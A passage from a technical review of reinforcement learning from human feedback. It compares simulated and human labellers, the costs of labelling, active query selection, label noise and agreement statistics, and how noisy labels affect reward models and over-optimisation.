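| Pong | People similar or slightly worse | People clearly worse | Similar (18.6 against 18.5) |
| Q*bert | People worse | Similar | People better (11,302 against 8,171) |

No game gave the same result in all three studies, so the gap between people and a program can't be a fixed property of the task. The training algorithms and starting points differed. Ibarz and colleagues' policies started from expert play, which may be why they avoided the problem on the first level of Q*bert.

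The labellers also had different amounts of supervision. The workers for Uni-RLHF saw five examples that experts had labelled and explained, and the organisers discarded answers that fell below a set accuracy on a sample of expert-labelled pairs. In a test on one driving task, these measures brought the workers' agreement with the experts to 98%. Such labels come from people but mostly reproduce the experts' view of the task, so they are weak evidence of how a crowd would answer without these checks.

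### Does the best method stay the best?

The order of the methods could stay the same even if their scores shift from one teacher to another. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a small scale with three methods that learn from fixed recordings. The paper's own method, DPPO, uses no reward model and trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. The other two methods use a reward model called Preference Transformer, which can give some moments of a clip more weight than others. One then trains the policy with the offline algorithm IQL, and the other uses CQL.

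With human labels on recordings of walking and hopping robots, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. When An and colleagues switched to a perfect simulated teacher, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. The ranking stayed the same, but a laboratory with only the simulated results might have abandoned the CQL version, which was just 5.6 points behind the IQL version with human labels. For some of the tasks, An and colleagues labelled the clips themselves.

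Uni-RLHF allows a larger comparison. It combines three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two kinds of reward model, a simple neural network and a transformer, and trains each combination on both crowd labels and simulated labels. These are the average scores on nine sets of recordings of walking, hopping and running robots:

| Algorithm and reward model | Simulated labels | Crowd labels |
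|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 (1st) | 51.9 (5th) |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 (2nd) | 73.3 (1st) |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 (3rd) | 69.1 (3rd) |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 (4th) | 71.8 (2nd) |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 (5th) | 55.7 (4th) |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 (6th) | 50.1 (6th) |

The combination that scored best with simulated labels came fifth with crowd labels. Each score averages only three runs, but this combination did worse with crowd labels on all nine sets of recordings, so one unlucky run can't explain the drop. The better reward model for TD3BC also changes with the labels. The simple network is 11 points better with simulated labels but 20 points worse with crowd labels. For IQL and CQL, the same reward model is better with both kinds of labels.

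The ranking of the algorithms is more stable elsewhere in the benchmark. On tasks with a robot hand, IQL beat CQL and CQL beat TD3BC, whichever labels and reward model they used.

IQL's scores barely changed between human and simulated teachers in either study, but that may not make it a safe choice or show that the teachers agree. Both studies used D4RL, a collection of recordings on which Shin and colleagues had found that many policies score well even with a meaningless reward. Where the labels hardly affect the score, human and simulated labels will lead to the same score even if they disagree.

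The reversals probably occur because simulated teachers value a clip by adding up the values of its steps, as many reward models assume, while people may judge it by one striking moment. A reward model that relies on this assumption would then have an advantage in simulation that disappears with people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that learned rewards are better when the assumed model of choice is closer to how people choose. It proposes interfaces that lead people to answer more as the model assumes.

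This explanation fits the transformer's recovery with TD3BC, since a transformer can pick out the key events in a clip. But it doesn't fit IQL's results on the same robots, where the simple network stayed ahead with crowd labels.

Muslimani and Taylor tested a ranking of methods directly with people. Their method, SDP, takes recordings of poor behaviour, such as random movement, labels every step with the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on these steps before anyone answers a query. With simulated teachers, adding SDP to four existing methods on nine tasks significantly improved results in 23 of the 36 cases and never made them significantly worse.

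Sixteen people then each gave preferences for both SDP and PEBBLE, one of the four existing methods. Seven people taught a pendulum to swing up, giving 40 answers per policy, and 12 taught a pole on a cart to do the same, giving 48. SDP did significantly better than PEBBLE on both tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning. This matched the ranking from simulation, and on the cart task SDP did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher.

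It is unsurprising that the ranking held, because SDP gets its head start before the teacher gives any answers, so its advantage depends little on who the teacher is. Muslimani and Taylor also chose the two tasks because they need few answers, which left people little time to tire or to drift from the benchmark's definition of success. They found no significant differences by age, gender or education, but with 16 participants, 12 of whom had a background in AI, the study could have detected only very large differences.

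Other recent studies with people are about as small. *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared human and simulated teachers with 18 users, assigning different users to different conditions. In a group of that size, a few unusually careful or careless people can create what looks like an effect of the condition. The 2026 studies of LEMUR and of video-based optimal transport were even smaller. Samples this small can confirm that a method works with people, but they can't establish which of two similar methods works better.

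### When a program is a good substitute

Results with simulated teachers predict results with real people well when everyone can see what counts as success. *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) splits a task between two policies. The upper one proposes intermediate goals, such as a doorway on the way to another room, and the lower one learns to reach them. The teacher only compares proposed goals, which a script can do by measuring their distances to the final target. On two tasks, moving through four rooms and pushing a block across a table, human answers differed from the script's in 10 to 20% of cases, and the policies learned at a similar speed with either teacher.

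Zhou and colleagues infer that simulated labels could replace human ones in their other experiments. The evidence for this is weak, because they did only one run with human labels on each task, compared with five with simulated labels. Their design also limits the effect of bad labels, since the lower policy learns to reach goals without any human answers. Bad labels would do more harm to a robot that depended on the learned reward for every movement.

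Simulated teachers predict results with real people less well when the benchmark's reward is only a rough attempt at what people want. In Uni-RLHF's driving tasks, the simulated teacher consults a reward that combines eight factors, but policies are scored by the share of attempts that succeed. Policies trained directly on that reward succeeded 70% of the time on average, those trained on simulated labels 63%, and those trained on crowd labels 71%. In one of the three scenarios, the policy trained on crowd labels succeeded in 70% of attempts and the one trained on simulated labels in 52%. Here simulation underestimated results with people, whereas on Metcalf and colleagues' robot it overestimated them. The tasks for which engineers most need human answers are more like driving than standing, because a good reward for them is hard to write.

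Metcalf and colleagues still recommend simulated labels for developing methods and for testing what each part of a method contributes. The evidence supports this for large effects, such as SDP's head start, and for the stage of training when the teacher is still being queried. It doesn't support using simulation to predict a policy's final quality or to choose between methods with similar scores. In Uni-RLHF's table, the two best combinations were about one point apart with simulated labels and 21 points apart with crowdsourced labels.

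## What do human answers cost, and does choosing the questions well reduce the cost?

A human answer can cost less than a cent. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for the same run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because the computing cost would remain even if the labels were free.

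That estimate covers only the seconds a person spends answering. It leaves out repeated votes, rejected work, training, software for showing the clips and time spent waiting for the next question. It also assumes that anyone can answer after watching two short clips, which isn't true of a comparison between two pieces of medical advice.

### What goes into the price of a label

Muslimani and Taylor used 40 or 48 answers per policy, *Residual Reward Models* used 400, and Christiano and colleagues used 700 for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game. The first two studies needed fewer answers partly because their methods gave the reward model a head start.

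The number of answers is a poor measure of the human time required, because the time per answer depends on what people have to look at. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of a task. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time, because their clips lasted only one or two seconds. Even shorter clips would have saved little time, because people needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and each answer would have given the reward model less information. The team therefore chose the shortest length at which judging time still grew in proportion to the length of the clip.

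People can spend longer waiting to answer questions than answering them. In Muslimani and Taylor's study, each trial lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and each participant gave a total of 80 or 96 answers for two policies. If one trial covered both policies, participants spent 38 to 68 seconds per answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds. Most of the extra time was probably spent on instructions and on waiting while the policy trained. Christiano and colleagues avoided the waiting by letting the policy train while people answered, but many later methods stop training at fixed intervals to ask a batch of questions.

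Asking several people the same question multiplies the cost. Metcalf and colleagues collected about 280,000 answers for three tasks, with 50 people voting on each pair. Even at three to five seconds per answer, that is 233 to 389 hours of work. Quality checks also add to the cost, because someone has to prepare the test questions and the project usually pays for the answers it throws away.

The interface also affects how many useful labels a project gets for its money. *Residual Reward Models* used one that plays two animations side by side and records a press of the left or right arrow key. It asked volunteers to avoid ties so that every query would produce a decision. This saves queries but forces people to choose between animations that look equally good to them, and in Lee and colleagues' simulations, ties had done no harm and sometimes helped.

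A simple formula combines the costs that grow with the number of labels:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N \times v}{1 - d} \times \frac{s}{3600} \times w$$

Here $N$ is the number of labels, $v$ the number of votes per label, $d$ the share of answers that fail a quality check, $s$ the seconds of paid time per answer and $w$ the hourly pay. The formula excludes the cost of instructions and software. The table applies the formula to 5,000 labels with no rejected answers. The first row reproduces the 2017 estimate, and the next two change one input each. The last row assumes, for illustration, that an expert earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes to compare two long answers from a language model.

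| Arrangement | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One quick answer per pair, 3.6 seconds each, $7.25 an hour | 5 | $36 |
| The same, but with 50 seconds of paid time per answer because people wait | 69 | $503 |
| Quick answers, 50 votes per pair | 250 | $1,813 |
| One expert answer per pair, 10 minutes each, $100 an hour | 833 | $83,333 |

If a quality check rejects a fifth of the answers, the cost in every row rises by a quarter. A method that halves the number of labels saves $18 in the first row and almost $42,000 in the last. Christiano and colleagues' remark about diminishing returns therefore holds for quick judgements by non-experts, but not for slow judgements by experts.

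### Why the timing of answers matters

Labels are most useful when they concern the policy's current behaviour. If people stop answering for a while, the policy keeps training on an outdated reward model. If they then answer a large batch at once, many of the labels cover the same stage of training. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this clustering is one reason human labels sometimes did worse than simulated ones in Atari games. Clustering also explains how a single contractor who departed from the usual schedule could make training on the hopping robot progress irregularly.

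They planned to ask many questions early in training and fewer later. The number of queries per step would fall in inverse proportion to the number of steps completed, so the stretch from one million to two million steps would get about as many labels as the stretch from two million to four million. The early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start, and the later ones correct the reward model as new behaviour appears. With real contractors, the team could follow this schedule only approximately.

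*Residual Reward Models* tests in simulation how often to ask for answers. On robot-arm tasks, PEBBLE, a widely used preference-learning method, usually receives 50 answers every 5,000 steps, or 5,000 answers in 500,000 steps. Its success rate fell below 60% when it received only five answers at each interval, a total of 500. The rate also fell below 60% when PEBBLE received 50 answers only every 20,000 steps, even though the total of 1,250 was more than twice as large.

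Delay also makes corrections less useful. In a correction, an expert takes over the controls when the policy makes a mistake. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle drifting off its path. If the expert takes over just before it hits a tree, the policy learns how to avoid trees but may not learn how to stay on the path. In their simulated tasks, policies learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones. The delays occurred naturally, because experts sometimes reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the vehicle would recover. In Zhu and colleagues' method, experts also report how late they were, which takes a little extra effort per correction, and their answers are used to work out which earlier actions to avoid.

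### How software chooses a question

Active query selection tries to choose the pairs whose labels will improve the reward model most, which requires some measure of the model's uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

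This rule is called ensemble disagreement. Another common rule, entropy, averages the models' predictions and picks the pair whose average is closest to 50%. A third, information gain, estimates how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about which reward model is right. Zhou and Biyik take it from earlier work by Bıyık and colleagues on asking people easy questions:

$$\text{gain} = H\big(\bar{p}\big) - \text{average of } H(p_\theta), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

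Here $p_\theta$ is the chance that a person prefers clip $A$ if reward model $\theta$ is right, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of $p_\theta$ over all plausible reward models. $H$ is entropy, which measures the uncertainty about an answer in bits, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for a coin toss. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the right reward model were known, because people don't always answer as it predicts. The difference is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward model, which is the only part an answer can reduce.

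Suppose there are just two plausible reward models, equally likely to be right. The table compares the three rules on five pairs of clips.

| Pair | Chance of $A$, model 1 | Chance of $A$, model 2 | Entropy (bits) | Disagreement (variance) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.203 | 0.71 |
| Moderate | 70% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
| Lopsided | 99% | 65% | 0.68 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
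| Close call | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Obvious | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 50% on both pairs, so each has a total uncertainty (entropy) of 1 bit. On the clear pair, each model alone leaves 0.29 bits, so an answer gains 0.71 bits. On the close call, each model alone leaves 0.97 bits, so an answer gains only 0.03. One answer to the clear pair therefore provides about as much information as 25 answers to the close call, but a program that picks questions by entropy ranks the two pairs equally.

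Disagreement and information gain both rank the clear pair first and the close call far below it, but they differ on the moderate and lopsided pairs. Information gain favours the lopsided pair because a surprising answer would reveal so much. If the person chose $B$, the chance that model 1 is right would fall from 50% to about 3%.

Software can't list every plausible reward model, so it works with a sample. Zhou and Biyik used a small neural network and assumed that most of the uncertainty about its weights lies along 200 directions in weight space. A standard tracking algorithm, the extended Kalman filter, updates the estimate along those directions after every answer. Drawing 100 reward models from the estimate then takes little computation, and the software uses them to calculate the information gain for each candidate pair. An ensemble requires training each model separately, so Zhou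 and Biyik's ensemble had only five.

### Informative questions and answerable questions

Early in training, the most informative questions can also be easy. If one plausible reward model rewards speed and another rewards upright posture, comparing a fast, stooped run with a slow, upright walk will separate them, and a person who cares about either can answer without hesitating. Once such answers have narrowed the options, the remaining models may differ only in how much speed better posture is worth. To separate those, the software has to show pairs in which the better posture roughly makes up for the lost speed, and people hesitate and make mistakes on such pairs.

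Choosing the easiest questions doesn't solve the problem. In Metcalf and colleagues' test, high-agreement pairs did worse than random ones, possibly because many of them were like the obvious pair in the table, which everyone can answer but which gives the reward model no new information.

Information gain balances the two aims only if the software assumes the right error rate for people. Suppose it assumes that people answer a pair as the right reward model predicts 95% of the time, but they do so only 60% of the time. The software selects the pair because it calculates an expected gain of 0.71 bits, when the correct error rate would give only 0.03. After a single answer, it also assigns 95% probability to one of the two models, and 40% of the time that model is the wrong one. Active selection can then do more harm than random choice, because it favors pairs whose difficulty the software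 has underestimated.

The same calculation suggests that collecting many votes on each pair is an inefficient way to gather information, provided that the reward model's training allows for errors in single answers. If each voter is right 70% of the time, one answer gives about 0.12 bits. Fifty votes on a single pair can never give more than 1 bit in total, whereas single answers on 50 different pairs can give up to 5.9 bits if the information from the pairs doesn't overlap. Repeated votes are still useful for measuring disagreement.

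### Does choosing questions work?

Choosing the questions on which reward models disagree most does not always help, even without human error. Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random choice using a simulated teacher, and in some tasks it made performance worse. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of the information.

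Zhou and Biyik tested whether choosing questions by information gain improves a reward model's predictions, using 12 sets of recordings that included walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. Each method started with eight labels and then received 60 more. A simulated teacher gave the labels and made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15% of pairs. They scored each reward model by how well it predicted the answers to 3,000 other comparisons, averaged over the course of learning.

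Choosing the questions clearly helped three of the five methods. The ensemble improved most, by 0.12. Zhou and Biyik's own method improved by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant. With random questions, their method still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones, so a better estimate of the reward contributed more than better questions. Choosing questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain gave their method no advantage over random questions.

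Better predictions also did not produce better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, every method led to similar performance. This may be partly because the recordings came from D4RL, where many tasks hardly need a reward. Still, someone who wants a working robot gains little from needing fewer labels if only the reward model's predictions improve.

The advantage of choosing questions disappeared when Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with human labels from the Uni-RLHF crowd. None of the five methods predicted the crowd's answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They think this happened because people in the crowd had different preferences, while their method assumes a single labeller. Human error could also be responsible, since the software's settings were suited to a fairly reliable teacher. The test was also somewhat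 artificial, because the software could only choose among pairs that the crowd had already labelled. It shows that choosing questions by information gain can fail on pooled human labels, but not how well it would work with one person answering questions chosen for them.

A more successful study with people gave the software better information about what it needed to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from demonstrations. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, for example, but pays little attention to how close the arm gets to people. Ordinary active selection treats the demonstrations as equally reliable on every point, so it can waste its first questions on correcting false conclusions. Merker and colleagues instead sort the features of the task into three groups:

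- The demonstrations covered the feature well, such as distance from a laptop: the software keeps what it has learned.
- The demonstrations neglected a relevant feature, such as distance from people: the software discards what it has learned and starts with no opinion.
- The feature is irrelevant, such as distance from an apple: the software assumes that its weight is close to zero.

Choosing questions by information gain then favours pairs of movements that differ on the neglected features. Before the questions, the person is also told which feature's importance is still uncertain and asked to focus on it. This makes difficult comparisons simpler, which addresses the conflict between informative and answerable questions.

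In simulation, the sorted starting point improved the score by 13% after five queries and 11% after ten, compared with ordinary active selection. Twelve people then answered ten queries for each of two tasks under all four combinations of ordinary or sorted start, with or without the explanation. The sorted start and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and together by more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier with an explanation and reported a lower workload.

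Ten questions were enough because the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features. A neural network that learns from raw movements or images has far more to learn. The researchers also gave the software the correct sorting in the user study, but in real use it would sometimes put features in the wrong group. They told participants the four goals of the task and showed them examples of good behaviour, so the study measured how efficiently people could communicate a given goal, not how well the software could discover their own. All four combinations used information gain to choose questions, so the study doesn't show whether this works better than choosing them at random when people give the answers.

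The explanations also had a drawback, because answers that judge only one feature contain no information about how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with one neglected feature, the score rose and then fell as more of these answers came in. Some participants noticed the problem, and one wasn't sure "how much to prioritize [the feature] over the other factors". Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus once the neglected feature is settled, but they haven't tested this with people.

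### Starting with something cheaper than answers

The first few hundred answers often teach the reward model things it could learn without asking people, such as that flailing is bad. Muslimani and Taylor's SDP teaches it these things from recordings of poor behaviour. SDP also trains the policy briefly before anyone answers a query, so that people see some new behaviour instead of more flailing. In a version that uses ratings instead of comparisons, 60 ratings from a simulated teacher were enough on some tasks for the policy to match one trained on the true reward.

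The recordings can come from a different task. Data from a half-trained policy for standing helped a simulated robot learn to walk about as much as data from the walking task did. But SDP gives every recorded step the lowest reward, so it mislabels any good ones. Muslimani and Taylor found that this did little harm when the recordings were poor, but the risk grows as the recordings improve.

*Residual Reward Models* starts from a rough reward function instead. If $r_0$ is the rough reward and $r'$ is a correction learned from people's answers, the policy trains on

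$$\hat{r} = r_0 + r'$$

The rough reward can come from an engineer's best guess, a language model's code, or a reward model fitted to demonstrations. For many robot-arm tasks, a guess can be as simple as a penalty for the distance between the hand and the object. The answers then only need to correct the difference between the rough reward and what people want. The correction also has a limited range, which keeps training stable.

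With five simulated answers per interval, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with an engineer's or a language model's guess still succeeded at least 85% of the time. They also did better when some labels were wrong. On a button-pressing task with 10% of labels wrong, an existing method succeeded 16% of the time. The same method succeeded 99% of the time when it started from an engineer's guess, 91% with a language model's guess and 47% with one fitted to demonstrations. With 15% of labels wrong, no version reached 50%. In the window-opening test with 400 human answers, the version with an engineer's guess learned faster than PEBBLE and succeeded more often.

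These savings require extra work. The version fitted to demonstrations needed 50 of them, and demonstrations usually take more effort than comparisons. In the other versions, an engineer has to write the guess or a language model's code has to be checked. For a task such as giving good advice, a simple guess may not exist. But where one does, the evidence for starting from it is stronger than the evidence for active selection, because the benefit doesn't depend on software predicting which questions people can answer.

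### Learning from how long people take

Software can also record how long each answer takes, at almost no cost. A quick answer may indicate a strong preference and a slow one a weak preference. The label alone doesn't show how strong the preference is, which matters most when many anonymous people answer.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a standard model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence accumulates in a person's mind with some randomness, and it drifts towards one option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in value between the two. The person answers when the total reaches $b$ for option $A$ or $-b$ for option $B$. A larger $b$ means a more cautious person. The chance of choosing $A$ is then

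$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model extended to predict response time as well as choice. For example, suppose that $b = 1$, and that 70% of people slightly prefer $A$ ($v = 0.5$) while 30% strongly prefer $B$ ($v = -2$). The average value difference is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 2 = -0.25$, so $B$ is better on average. But 52% of the answers favour $A$, so a reward model trained only on choices will rank $A$ higher however many labels it gets. Response times help reveal how strong the preferences are, because people with the strong preference take about half as long to answer on average.

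Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by counting each answer as $+1$ or $-1$, multiplying it by a weight that is larger for quick answers, and averaging the results. They estimate $b$ from the response times. They prove that this average approaches the true average preference as the number of answers grows, even if each person answers only once and nobody records who they are.

They also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. On a measure of similarity where 1 is a perfect match, the estimate from 5,000 choices with response times reached about 0.998, while the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because choices alone already came very close.

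Labels for robots and language models would be a harder test. The theory assumes that everyone is equally cautious, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Labellers who compare two clips or two long answers spend much of the recorded time watching or reading rather than deciding. They may also answer slowly because they are distracted, not because they are torn. The model can allow for a fixed period of watching or reading, but when that period varies with the person and the material, a fast reader could look like someone with strong preferences.

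## How noisy are human answers, and what does the noise do to the learned reward?

Most methods for reducing the number of labels needed rely on the typical answer being roughly right. The damage from wrong answers depends on how many there are and on whether people make mistakes independently or all make the same ones.

### Random slips and shared errors

Suppose each labeller picks the wrong clip 20% of the time, and one person's slips have nothing to do with another's. When three people vote on a pair, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them slip:

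$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

If people err independently, taking the majority of three votes cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%, and taking the majority of five cuts it to 5.8%. Voting doesn't remove errors that people share, however. If 2D video misleads everyone about the same fifth of the pairs, the error rate stays at 20% even with fifty votes, and the errors are hard to notice because everyone agrees.

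Random slips also make preferences look weaker than they are. If a careful person would choose clip $A$ over clip $B$ 95% of the time, and slips reverse 20% of the answers, the share of labels for $A$ is

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.77$$

The Bradley–Terry model converts 95% into a reward gap of 2.94 and 77% into a gap of 1.21, so the slips leave $A$ ahead but remove more than half its lead. Weak preferences shrink less, with a 60% preference becoming 56% and its gap falling from 0.41 to 0.24. The strong preference was worth about seven times as much as the weak one before the slips and only five times as much afterwards. A robot that can avoid a spill by working more slowly would then give too little weight to the spill.

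### What agreement rates measure

Researchers seldom know which labels are wrong, so they usually report how often people agree. Two labellers who each mislabel 20% of pairs, independently, agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). But the rate would also be 68% if nobody made a mistake and, for each pair, one person in five preferred the other option.

Recent datasets report levels of agreement for very different kinds of judgement. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared finished work from their own occupations, spending over an hour on each comparison. For *JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues asked 51 lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. Annotators for *TaP* (2025) judged 300 pairs of texts.

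A plain percentage can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, like the Fleiss' kappa that Metcalf and colleagues reported, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people use each answer. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checking the benchmark's materials gave the same verdict 97.75% of the time on one question. Nearly all their verdicts fell into one category, so they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance, and kappa was −0.01.

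For graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "much better", researchers often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts mild disagreements less than severe ones. If one person finds response 1 slightly better and another finds response 2 slightly better, the weighted kappa barely drops, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model still receives two opposite labels.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) report weighted kappa for comparisons of chatbot answers. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa for pairs of videos. Its annotators first labelled batches of 200 pairs, discussing their disagreements after each batch, until their agreement stabilised.

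| Source | What people judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Professional work | Experts who agree | 71% |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality of legal documents | Match with the majority of other lawyers | 66% |
| *TaP* | Pairs of texts | Annotators who agree | Nearly 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbot answers in the MultiPref dataset | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Wang and colleagues | Chatbot answers, all labels | Weighted kappa | 0.49 |
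| Wang and colleagues | Chatbot answers, filtered labels | Weighted kappa | 0.88 |
| *Reward Lightning* | Pairs of videos | Fleiss' kappa | 0.68 |

The rise in kappa from 0.49 to 0.88 comes from removing answers. Wang and colleagues collected three to five answers per pair, on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better). They kept the three answers closest to one another and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. They then dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, 22% of the samples.

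Suppose five people answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records that response 2 is better. It drops the answers of the two people who preferred response 1, one of them strongly. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) filtered answers in much the same way for over 40,000 pairs and reports a kappa of 0.89. Figures like these depend on the filtering as well as on how much people agreed.

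### Disagreement without mistakes

Zhang and colleagues examined the disputed pairs that such filters remove. In MultiPref, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset of rated answers, the figure was 24%.

They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes. Answer length contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and neither length is wrong. Vague requests contributed to about a fifth of the disputes. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or taken more seriously than others, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The causes overlap, and identifying them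 involves some guesswork. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs separately, their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.6.

Much of the disagreement is therefore a difference in taste rather than label noise, since each label can match its annotator's considered judgement. The scores of reward models trained in the usual way hardly reflect this disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average ratings scored two answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, 1.34 apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 apart when most annotators called a tie. A policy trained on such a model learns to satisfy one side of the dispute.

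### Do people notice when their answer changes?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the preferences they record. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, participants saw the chosen answer alone on a new page and were asked why it was better. Four times per participant, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labeled as the participant's choice.

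Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because in ordinary labelling nobody swaps the answers and the software stores the choice before anyone explains it. The page also hid the alternative, so participants had to rely on memory, while professional labelling software often keeps both answers in view. The test also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation described the answer the participant had chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. In 21% it described the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was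 too vague to tell.

The test does show that written explanations are a weak check on labels. It also suggests that labellers may not notice if faulty software records the wrong choice. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from a language model. Nobody found the bug until months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

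Another result from the same study is less dramatic but more relevant to ordinary labels. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons of chatbot answers from the AI company Anthropic. Participants' choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, while random choices would have matched 50%. Anthropic's own researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time.

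### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs after reversing some of the labels at random. Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, the share of unseen pairs on which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

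The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model also ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Most of this didn't show up in accuracy because many of the changes cancelled out.

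The gap should shrink, because a reward model that fits noisier labels correctly has to become less confident. Under the Bradley–Terry model, random reversals should halve the gap for a 95% preference at an error rate of about 15%, and for a 60% preference at about 25%. The smaller gap still matters because language-model training usually weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the gap halves and the penalty stays the same, people's preferences have half as much influence.

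Label errors did much more damage when they fell on close pairs. Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, which nearly destroyed the signal, or the 30% with the largest gaps, which left it largely intact. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model after errors on close pairs, compared with 23% after errors on clear pairs and 44% when half of all labels were reversed at random.

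This is worrying because people are least reliable on close calls. It also seems to conflict with the simulations of Li and colleagues, in which confusing similar clips sometimes did little damage. One likely reason is that Wu reversed every close call, while an unsure person would get about half of them right. If the better of two polite, correct answers is usually the more concise one, random choices would teach the reward model nothing about concision, but consistently reversed choices would teach it to prefer rambling. Wu's labels are therefore more like those of people who share a mistake about fine distinctions than those of people who are unsure.

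### When the score rises and the quality doesn't

Over-optimisation occurs when raising a reward model's score further stops improving real quality or makes it worse. Wu tested for it by having a small language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests. Each corrupted reward model was used to select the highest-scoring answer, starting with the first answer alone, then choosing from 2, 4 and so on up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers.

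The original model's score for the selected options rose by 0.335 when it selected them itself, but didn't rise at all when a model trained on 50% reversed labels selected them. The corrupted model's own score still kept rising as the number of options grew.

Selection explains both halves of this result. Labels with half their answers reversed at random contain no information, so they could not have led to any improvement. The highest of 64 random scores is still higher, on average, than the highest of two. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 64 is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. A rising score during training is therefore no evidence that the policy is getting better.

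Less extreme noise removes only part of the gain from picking the top-scoring answer. Suppose half of the variation in a reward model's scores reflects quality and half is random error, with both following bell curves. The top-scoring answer will then be better than average, but half of its apparent lead will be error.

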